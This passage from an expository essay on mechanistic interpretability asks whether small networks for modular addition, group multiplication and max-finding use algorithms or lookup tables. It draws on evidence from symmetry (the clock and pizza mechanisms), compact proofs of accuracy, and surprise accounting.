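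The absence of reuse is weak evidence that a network is a lookup table. If a network has several copies of the same subroutine, each copy still handles a huge number of inputs, so the network also meets the working definition of an algorithm. Copying may also be the only way to work quickly, since one adder can't compute two sums at the same time.

Copies behave differently from a shared subroutine when something changes. Suppose the row for 7, 5 and no carry in the 200-row table for column addition gives 3 instead of 2. If all ten columns use that table, about one sum in twenty comes out wrong, and the error can be in any column. If each column has its own copy and only the hundreds copy is wrong, about one sum in two hundred comes out wrong, always in the hundreds digit. In Davies's terms, the copied mechanism has a common factor for each column but none for the rule that all the columns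 follow.

Copies also have to be learned separately, as the incomplete second table in Wang's network shows. Exact copies can be described briefly, by describing one and adding "repeat ten times". But training rarely produces exact copies. Two parts of a network may do the same job with quite different weights, and then the main reason for calling them copies is that they give the same answers, which is extensional equivalence on a smaller scale. Each of the two adders in the networks of Csordás and colleagues has only 10,000 possible inputs, and a mask that separates one adder from the other doesn't show whether either is a table.

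## Does the mechanism exploit the symmetries of the task?

Column addition can use the same small table in every column because multiplying two numbers by ten also multiplies their sum by ten. This is a symmetry of addition, since changing the inputs this way changes the answer predictably. A mechanism can use symmetries to handle many inputs together.

### How much a symmetry saves

In addition modulo p, raising a by t and lowering b by t doesn't change the answer. For p = 5, such changes connect (3, 4) to (4, 3), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which all have the answer 2. For p = 113, they divide the 12,769 pairs into 113 classes of 113 connected pairs each. A mechanism that could tell which class a pair belongs to would need to store only 113 answers, which take about 770 bits, compared with about 87,000 for the full table.

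Symmetries that change the answer can reduce the number of stored answers even further. Raising a by s and b by t raises the answer by s + t. Every pair can be reached from (0, 0) this way, so a single stored answer, 0 + 0 = 0, is enough.

Counting classes shows how much storage a mechanism could avoid by using the symmetry, but not how much computation it needs instead. To find a pair's class, a mechanism could lower b to 0 and raise a by the same amount, which turns (a, b) into (a + b, 0). That step already performs the addition, so the 113 stored answers only repeat its result. If the mechanism stores a single answer, all the computation goes into finding s + t.

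The changes also have to be simple. If any rearrangement of the inputs counted as a symmetry, a table of random answers would have many, because swapping two inputs that share an answer leaves the table unchanged. But a list of those swaps would be about as long as the table, whereas the rule "raise a by t and lower b by t" takes one line and covers every pair.

### Why a flat table has the symmetry too

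Symmetry is a property of the function being computed, so the answers of any correct system have it, even if the system is a flat lookup table. Checking the answers for symmetry therefore reveals nothing about how the system produces them.

Looking inside the network doesn't immediately help either. In the hand-built table network, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 moves the activity from the hidden unit for (3, 4) to the one for (4, 3). Activity at every other unit moves in the same pattern, so the whole hidden layer responds regularly to the symmetry. It would do so even if the table held random answers, because the answers are stored only in the connections that leave the hidden layer.

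A useful criterion must therefore also consider how many internal values are involved. The table network needs 12,769 hidden values to respond this regularly. A mechanism exploits the symmetry if a much smaller set of internal values responds regularly and determines the answer.

A network that uses the symmetry of addition modulo 113 can represent each number from 0 to 112 with as few as two values. Suppose one fixed linear operation always turns the list of values for a into the list for a + 1, modulo 113. Applying the operation 113 times must then return the original list. If each list has only one value, the operation multiplies it by a constant whose 113th power is 1. The only such real constant is 1, so every number would have the same representation. With two values, the operation can be a rotation by k/113 of a full turn, where k is any whole number from 1 to 112. This places the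 numbers at different points on a circle, so two values are enough to distinguish them, whereas a one-hot encoding uses 113.

### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found circles like this in their transformer for p = 113. Each circle has a frequency k, which is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around it. With w = 2πk/113, the mechanism has three steps:

1. Place a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
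2. Add the angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the remainder of a + b.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this mechanism the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* because it works like counting three hours on from ten o'clock. Adding t to a and subtracting t from b changes neither value in step 2, so all 113 pairs in a class lead to the same intermediate result and the same scores.

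A single circle gives the right answer only by a narrow margin. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. If the five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

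Nanda and colleagues tested this account by fitting it to the network's scores for every pair and every possible answer. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation, and replacing the network's scores with the fitted ones reduced its error. The hidden layer affects the scores almost entirely through ten combinations of its units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error, and removing only those ten raised it above what the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal odds. The network's answer therefore depends on about ten internal values, whereas the table network needs 12,769.

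The network switched gradually from stored answers to circles. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different stages of training and measured the error on the training pairs. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network was memorising these pairs and the frequencies played no part. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them raised the error more and more, although the unaltered network's error stayed flat. During that time the network contained both memorised answers and a developing clock, so whether it exploited the symmetry was a matter of degree.

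Circles also appear in other kinds of networks. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most of a transformer's weights to −1 and +1 and still found a few dominant frequencies, though with more noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images learned modular addition from pictures of numbers, and it also combined periodic features using the trigonometric identities in step 2.

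### The pizza

The clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, and Zhong and colleagues found that some networks avoid this. They trained one-layer transformers for p = 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that it always gave a and b equal weight. The hidden layer then receives only the average of the two points on each circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

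On each circle, the averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices, which gives the pizza its name. The hidden layer roughly doubles the angle, and the score for c becomes approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor depends on a − b, which changes when a goes up and b goes down, so pairs in the same class get different scores.

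For p = 5 and frequency 1, the numbers are 72° apart. The pair (3, 4) has points at 216° and 288°. Their average is in the direction 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. Doubling 252° gives 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of the answer 2. The pair (0, 2) has points at 0° and 144°, and their average is in the direction 72° but only 0.31 from the centre. Doubling 72° also gives 144°. The scores for the five pairs with the answer 2 are:

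| Pair | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The pizza algorithm still gives the right answer the highest score in every row, but the lead falls from 0.69 to 0.21, so a little noise could change the answer. With an even modulus, the lead can disappear. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10.

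Using more than one circle fixes this. For p = 5, frequency 2 swaps the factors of the two weaker rows in the table, so (0, 2) gets 0.81 and (3, 4) gets 0.31. Adding the scores from both circles puts the right answer 1.12 ahead of the next-best answer for both pairs.

Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained network. When they kept only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly and failed completely at certain values of a − b. Its accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed three circles to answer every pair correctly. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

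The pizza breaks one symmetry in its scores but keeps others. Raising both a and b by t doesn't change a − b, and it shifts all the scores by 2t places, just as it shifts the answer. Swapping a and b makes no difference even inside the hidden layer, which receives only their average. The clock also breaks a symmetry. Doubling both a and b doubles the answer, but it has the same effect on the scores as doubling every frequency, and one of the doubled frequencies is 28, which Nanda's network doesn't use. A criterion that required a mechanism to respect every symmetry of its task would therefore exclude both mechanisms, though neither resembles a flat table.

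Mechanisms can also exploit the symmetry without using circles. The scores of the earlier network with three ReLU units depend only on the remainder, so every pair in a class gets the same scores. Muşat's small network adds numbers modulo 17 by placing each number at a point in a plane and summing the two points. These points often formed a grid. In a perfect grid, a step forward for a and a step back for b cancel out, so pairs with the same answer tend to land together. The more flaws the grid had, the fewer new pairs the network answered correctly.

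It isn't clear how common circles are. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained to perfect accuracy on new pairs, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Their test required the four main components of the embeddings to match pure waves almost exactly, so some of the other networks may have had imperfect circles. But some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues largely didn't explain how those networks worked.

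### A symmetry in disguise

Investigators can miss a symmetry if they arrange the inputs in the wrong order. Networks also learn to multiply modulo p, but earlier analyses found every frequency in their weights, with no small set standing out, so the mechanism looked much less orderly than a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent disorder to analysing the weights with frequencies that suit addition rather than multiplication.

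Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power, with an exponent called its discrete logarithm. For p = 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat, so 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². To multiply 3 by 4, add the exponents modulo 4, which gives 1, and 2¹ is 2. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. For p = 113, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the non-zero numbers form a cycle of length 112 under multiplication, which allows the same kind of wave analysis as addition does.

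When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies and its hidden units fall into groups by frequency, so the network is using a clock algorithm. Someone who had tried only the ordinary order might have taken the dense spectrum as a sign of stored answers. Failing to find a small symmetric representation is therefore weak evidence for a lookup table, because the result depends on which symmetries the investigator tried.

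### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into one. One element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and bracketing a series of combinations differently doesn't change the result. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, in which ab means doing shuffle b and then shuffle a. Adding an extra shuffle at the end of b and undoing it at the start of a leaves ab unchanged, so the 14,400 pairs of shuffles fall into 120 classes, each containing 120 pairs with the same result.

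In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks handle any finite group with a generalised clock. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network converts a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and taking the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the final product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

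In a network trained on card shuffles, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained about 85% of the variation in the scores. One uses four-by-four matrices, and the other records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The embeddings used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the matrices and one for odd or even. Chughtai and colleagues describe these embeddings as memorised lookup tables. On this account, the network has small tables with an entry for each of the 120 shuffles, and an operation that combines any two entries.

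Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. Their mechanism answers questions such as whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. It does if b moves the card to the place from which a fills place 5. A hidden unit can check this using the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, one for each place. It starts with the number for the place from which a fills place 5 and subtracts the number for the place to which b moves the card. If the places match, the result is zero and the unit stays off. If they don't, the unit responds when the result is positive, and a second unit with the signs reversed responds when it is negative. Both units are off only when the card from place 1 ends up in place 5.

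There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together the answers identify the shuffle. The 24 shuffles that leave the first card where it is form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another of the 24. The 24 shuffles that move the first card to place 5 form a shifted copy of that subgroup, called a coset.

The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart by their scores. Suppose a coset network scores each candidate shuffle by how many cards it puts in the right place. The correct shuffle scores 5, and no other can score more than 3, because two shuffles can't differ in only one place. This count is always one more than the trace of the corresponding four-by-four matrix. A good match between a network's scores and the traces therefore supports both accounts.

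Stander and colleagues looked for matrices and matrix multiplication in the weights and found neither, except for the single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. In 128 networks trained on shuffles of five cards and 100 trained on shuffles of six, the values of over 99% of hidden units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. They then replaced each unit's response with the absolute value of its input. Under the coset account, this should help because one unit can then detect every mismatch. The average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

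Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the hidden units multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues hadn't explained why a unit gives its cosets particular values. The choice of values matters because many that produce zero in the right cases would still work badly. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of points. For the four-by-four matrices, the set can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each hidden unit is associated with two points from the set, one for each input. The units' contributions, combined over all pairs of points, give scores that respect the group's symmetry in both inputs.

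This explains why each group of researchers saw part of the pattern, since a unit's response to one input takes this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than another. The smallest set of points for the more common one has five members, so it needs 25 hidden units, while the smallest set for the other has ten, so it needs 100.

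But when Wu and colleagues tried to turn the new account into proofs of accuracy, they found that it fitted only about half of the 100 networks they had trained. Some of the other networks lacked units for certain pairs of points, and some combined the points inconsistently. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't fit, and the interventions had effects in the same direction as before. This weakens them as evidence for cosets, because a network with a different mechanism can pass the same tests.

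The dispute is about which algorithm the networks use. Both sides describe far fewer internal values than the 14,400 pairs, and describe them as responding regularly to the group's symmetries, so on either account these networks aren't flat tables. An investigator can sometimes rule out a table without knowing exactly which algorithm a network uses.

### One algorithm for modular addition?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) claims that the clock, the pizza and other networks for modular addition all carry out the same abstract algorithm. The paper calls it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an ancient method for splitting up a calculation. Since 91 is 7 × 13, one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is 10, because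 it is the only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders.

A prime such as 113 can't be split up this way, but waves can split it approximately. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so a hidden unit driven by it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, which form a coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave repeats roughly every six numbers, so the unit responds almost equally to numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few together leave only one.

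They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network has m frequencies chosen at random and adds their cosine scores for a modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4, and six have at least a 90% chance of giving a lead above 0.6. Nanda's network has five, which is within this range. The required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n, so a network for a much larger modulus needs few extra frequencies, while the size of a lookup table grows with n².

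The evidence covers ordinary feedforward networks and transformers of both the clock and pizza types, with one to four layers and many training settings. McCracken and colleagues replaced the input to each first-layer unit with one wave in a plus one wave in b, and in most settings the networks kept perfect accuracy. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n, for both prime and composite n. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learned about n/2 frequencies, or every frequency available. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

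The claim describes the waves convincingly, but whether networks run "the same algorithm" depends on the level of detail. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer unit driven by a wave of this kind responds to an approximate coset, so once the waves are established, much of the abstract algorithm follows. The abstract algorithm leaves out how the network combines the waves, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. As in Seiller's account of Euclid's method, a more detailed and a less detailed description can both be correct.

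McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. The support for this is weaker because it relies on Stander's coset account for card shuffles, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues also haven't tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and all possible shuffles.

### Predicting the representation from the task

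All these accounts came from studying networks after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, instead used a task's symmetry to calculate in advance what a network should learn. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, and each coordinate of a network's embedding assigns one value to each shuffle, so each coordinate is a vector in a 120-dimensional space. Jeong and colleagues prove that the task's symmetries divide this space into fixed blocks of 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions, and that a subspace respects the symmetries only if it consists of whole blocks.

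Together, the blocks make up the full space, in which every shuffle can have its own slot. This is the flat-table problem again, because the full space respects the symmetry just as well as the smaller subspaces do. But a network doesn't need the full space. The smallest subspace that respects the symmetry and tells all 120 shuffles apart has 16 dimensions, and there are only two of that size.

In 20 ordinary training runs, the networks took a median of 64,050 steps to answer new pairs correctly. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to one of the 16-dimensional subspaces, the median fell to 150 steps. With a random subspace of the same size, networks couldn't even fit their training pairs. A network confined to the block that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even can't tell the 60 shuffles of each kind apart, so it can get at most one pair in 60 right. Across 163 such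 restrictions, on several groups and tasks, accuracy levelled off, on average, within 3% of the calculated limit.

The restrictions show that a small symmetric representation is enough for the task, but not that ordinary training produces one. The 20 unrestricted runs are better evidence of that. At the start, about 13% of each embedding, measured by squared size, was in the subspace where training later concentrated it. By the end, the median was 90.5%. In eight of the 20 networks, however, the predicted representation made up only 33% to 58% of the final embedding, and these networks still answered new pairs correctly.

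### When the task has no symmetry

Most functions have no simple symmetry to exploit. In a table of 12,769 random answers, the chance that raising a and lowering b leaves every answer unchanged is about one in 10²⁶,⁰⁰⁰. A network that reproduced such a table would have no small symmetric representation, so the natural explanation would be that it stores the answers in a flat table.

But many functions without an obvious symmetry have short algorithms. A program of a few lines can test whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers, yet no shift other than 0 preserves the answer for every number. Adding a nonzero even number to 2 gives another even number, which isn't prime. Adding an odd number to 3 gives an even number, which is prime only if the odd number is −1, and adding −1 turns the prime 5 into 4.

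Exceptions cause a similar difficulty. If someone changes a single answer in the table for addition modulo 113, raising a and lowering b by the same amount no longer preserves every answer, whatever the amount. A network could still use a clock for the other 12,768 pairs and store the exception separately. A strict test for symmetry would miss the clock, so the test has to allow for symmetries with a few exceptions.

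Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation needs a task whose symmetries act directly on the inputs. For tasks without algebraic structure, such as naming a landmark's city, the subspace they look for is undefined, so symmetry can't be used to tell whether a mechanism is a table or an algorithm.

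## Does a short explanation of every answer show that there is an algorithm?

Even when a task has no symmetry, the length of the shortest explanation of a network's answers can tell us something about its mechanism. Running every input one at a time works even for a flat lookup table, so it doesn't show how the network works. An argument that establishes the answers are right in far fewer steps must use something that many inputs have in common inside the network.

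### Proofs that are shorter than a full test

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the lists. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

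A proof here consists of a program that takes in a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is a measure of the proof's length. A program that runs the network on every list returns the exact accuracy. A program that ignores the weights and returns 0 is much faster, but its bound is valid and useless.

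To find something in between, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks choose the largest number. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number in the list a share of its attention and copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would. In the list 12, 50, 7, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so 50 gets the highest score.

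They then wrote 102 proof programs that rely on this account to different degrees. The main ones gave these average results:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof requires knowing only that the network gets its answer by attending to one number, as Gross explains in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. The program checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the network is right on every list that has 50 as its largest number, 30 in last place and only 12s otherwise, and also on every such list with 7s instead of 12s. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this design must then be right on 12,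 50, 7, 30, because mixing 12s and 7s can't do more harm than the worse of the two does alone.

The number of cases therefore scales with the cube of 64, however long the lists are. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

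The sub-cubic programs take too few steps to go through every combination of three numbers. They examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for the combinations they skip. For example, they count the network as wrong whenever another number in the list is too close to the largest.

Adding up separate worst cases can give a bound far below any total that can occur. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to a score when some number y is 1, another part subtracts 10 when y is 1, and neither does anything when y is 0. The total is always 0. But the lowest contribution from the first part is 0 and the lowest from the second is −10, so adding them gives −10, which would require y to be 0 and 1 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. With this step, the sub-cubic proof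 guarantees 70.2% accuracy, compared with 34.9% without it, for about the same number of operations. The networks are the same in both cases, so a weak bound can be due to the proof method rather than the network.

### What a short proof leaves unexplained

The unexplained dimensions in the table are the free values that someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour if the proof is right about its structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as a lookup table of 2³⁰ values, with a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ lists.

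The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ values, roughly the size of three 64-by-64 grids. The first grid gives the attention each number gets, depending on the last number in the list. The second gives the scores each number produces when the head attends to it, and the third gives the last number's direct effect on the scores. A short explanation can therefore still contain tables, like those of names and predicates in Evans's structured speaker, but they are small and every list uses them. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter way to check the second grid, which describes the copying.

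Small irregularities are a bigger obstacle. The attention grid is almost perfectly regular, with one main pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise and barely affects the answers, but a proof has to allow for a larger effect. For example, if 100 leftover values are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their total is usually around 0.1 in size, but it could be as large as 1.

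The problem gets worse when the noise passes through several steps. The attention grid is a product of four matrices computed from the network's weights. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its main pattern and assuming that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors stay small, but it would require the operations that the shorter proof was supposed to avoid.

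This is the main reason shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds. Among proofs of the same type and length, however, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention grid was closer to the simple pattern, so a tight bound is evidence that the account behind it is true of the network.

### How short is short enough?

Even if every answer can be verified with a check much shorter than brute force, the network may still be a flat table. In the hand-built table network for addition modulo 113, an investigator can go through the hidden units once and confirm that each responds only to its own pair of inputs and connects only to the right answer. Brute force calculates all 12,769 units for each of the 12,769 pairs, so this check is thousands of times shorter.

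A better threshold is the number of inputs. The entries in a flat table are independent, so a program can't guarantee that an entry is right without reading it. To prove 70.2% accuracy for a flat table of all 16.8 million lists, a program would have to read about 11.8 million entries. The sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million operations, so these networks can't be flat tables. The cubic proof takes about two operations per list, so its length alone doesn't rule out a table for lists of four numbers. It does rule out a table for lists of 20 numbers, because the proof takes about 2²⁹ operations and there are 2¹²⁰ lists.

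Comparing sizes leads to the same conclusion here. Each network has about 8,300 parameters, or 270,000 bits at 32 bits each, while an arbitrary table for lists of four would take about 100 million bits. The proofs also show which regularity the network uses.

Wu and colleagues wrote proofs for their card-shuffling networks that were only about three times faster than brute force, taking 0.75 seconds on average instead of 2.20. These proofs take more steps than there are pairs of shuffles, so their length doesn't rule out a lookup table, but their content is more informative. The verification program builds an idealised network that follows the proposed account exactly. Because of the symmetry, the right answer in this network leads by the same margin for every pair, so one run is enough to find the margin. The program then uses the real weights to calculate a limit on how far the real scores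 can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the pairs for which the difference is too small to change the answer. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof program based on the coset account. All 100 networks showed the coset pattern, but the program guaranteed 0% for each of them because it had to allow for the worst values of the weights that the account does not specify. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a bound of zero is not strong evidence against one.

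### A hidden layer that approximates an integral

Proofs are harder for networks with a layer of hidden units, because each unit switches on for some inputs and off for others. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied such a layer in transformers that add modulo 59 by the pizza mechanism. The layer mainly doubles an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed this by testing every pair of inputs, which amounts to tabulating the layer's behaviour.

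Yip and colleagues examined the weights and found that each of the 512 hidden units responds mainly to one frequency k. Each unit has an input angle φ, which determines the sums it responds to most strongly, and an output angle, which determines the answers it favours. The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle, and the units for each frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

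This makes the layer's output close to an integral, the area under a curve. With w = 2πk/59, and leaving out a factor that is the same for all units of one frequency, a unit with input angle φ contributes roughly max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) to the score for answer c. With infinitely many evenly spaced units, the total would be

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

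where φ goes once around the circle. The result is highest when c is the right answer. A real network has finitely many units, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one for each unit. The height of a rectangle is the curve's value at the unit's angle, and its width comes from the unit's weights.

The integral also gives a short proof of an error bound. Yip and colleagues first separate out a linear part of the calculation, which is easy to describe. The remaining curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the maximum error in each rectangle's area depends only on its width and position, not on the inputs. One pass through the units then gives an error bound that holds for every pair and every answer, in time at most proportional to the number of parameters.

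For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the proven upper bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral. The actual error, which they found by running every input, was only 3% to 5%. The rectangles cover some stretches of the curve too heavily and others too lightly, and these errors partly cancel. The bound is much larger than the actual error because they don't know how to calculate this cancellation quickly. The bound also applies only to the hidden layer's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

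The pattern was common but not universal. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Together, those 100 networks used 358 frequencies, and the actual errors were all below 10% for 295 of them.

The pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the main network's scores, but the clock formula explained 98%, even though the network was supposed to be using the pizza formula. Looking inside the layer, Yip and colleagues found that most units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This extra response adds most to the right answer's lead on the pairs where the pizza formula gives it almost none, so the total scores look more like the clock formula's.

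### Counting surprise instead of steps

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming there is no hidden structure until someone points some out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. Anyone who found a pattern could then correct it. For the networks that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

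ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise in bits. This total combines how often something in the explanation worked out by chance with how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each receive all eight, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit gives TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, and the task is to explain why.

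| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Stating that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE then takes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, to specify.

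The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding places where a NOT gate could be. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes seven bits, one for each of the seven pairs. "Not (x and y)" means the same as "(not x) or (not y)", so with both patterns in place the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always gives TRUE and its output needs no further explanation.

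The pattern of NOT gates on its own reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that the circuit had little more structure, although seven more bits would have explained everything. ARC can be fairly confident that 23 bits is the best possible because it built the circuit, by choosing the top half at random and then making a negated copy.

The function always returns TRUE, so it is as simple as a function can be. Stating that doesn't lower the 23-bit total, because all 23 bits are about the gates and the statement only repeats the 256 outputs that needed explaining.

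### When a table is the best explanation

ARC also says that a lookup table can be a valid explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

For addition modulo 113, the total with no explanation is about 87,000 bits, the size of the table. If a network has stored random answers, no explanation does better than listing them. If it uses a clock, an explanation based on a few frequencies should need far fewer bits, although a full explanation would also have to cover the irregularities in the weights.

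In later work, ARC defines a full understanding of a network as an explanation whose total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. Someone who picks 12,769 random answers and writes them into a network's weights has made about 87,000 bits of choices, so by this definition, listing the answers would count as fully understanding that network.

The hand-built table for modular addition is a harder case because its entries follow a rule, so a few lines of code can generate all its weights. This flat table would look like an algorithm if we judged it by the length of its shortest description, but the pattern comes from modular addition itself, not from how the network finds its answers.

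Surprise accounting can avoid this mistake if investigators apply it as ARC did to the gates. ARC counted one bit for each of the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, even though a single sentence describes all seven. In the table network, an investigator would likewise have to confirm that each of the 12,769 units connects to the right answer, which brings the total back to about 87,000 bits.

A similar problem can arise when researchers simplify a network before explaining it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by their faithfulness and complexity, and proposes restructuring networks into simpler parts without changing the function they compute. But preserving the function isn't enough to show that the original network contains an algorithm. Someone could replace the table network with the three-unit network for modular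 addition, which gives the same answers, but the short explanation would then describe the replacement. This is McDermott's rewriting in reverse. The explanation applies to the original network only if its parts correspond to parts of that network.

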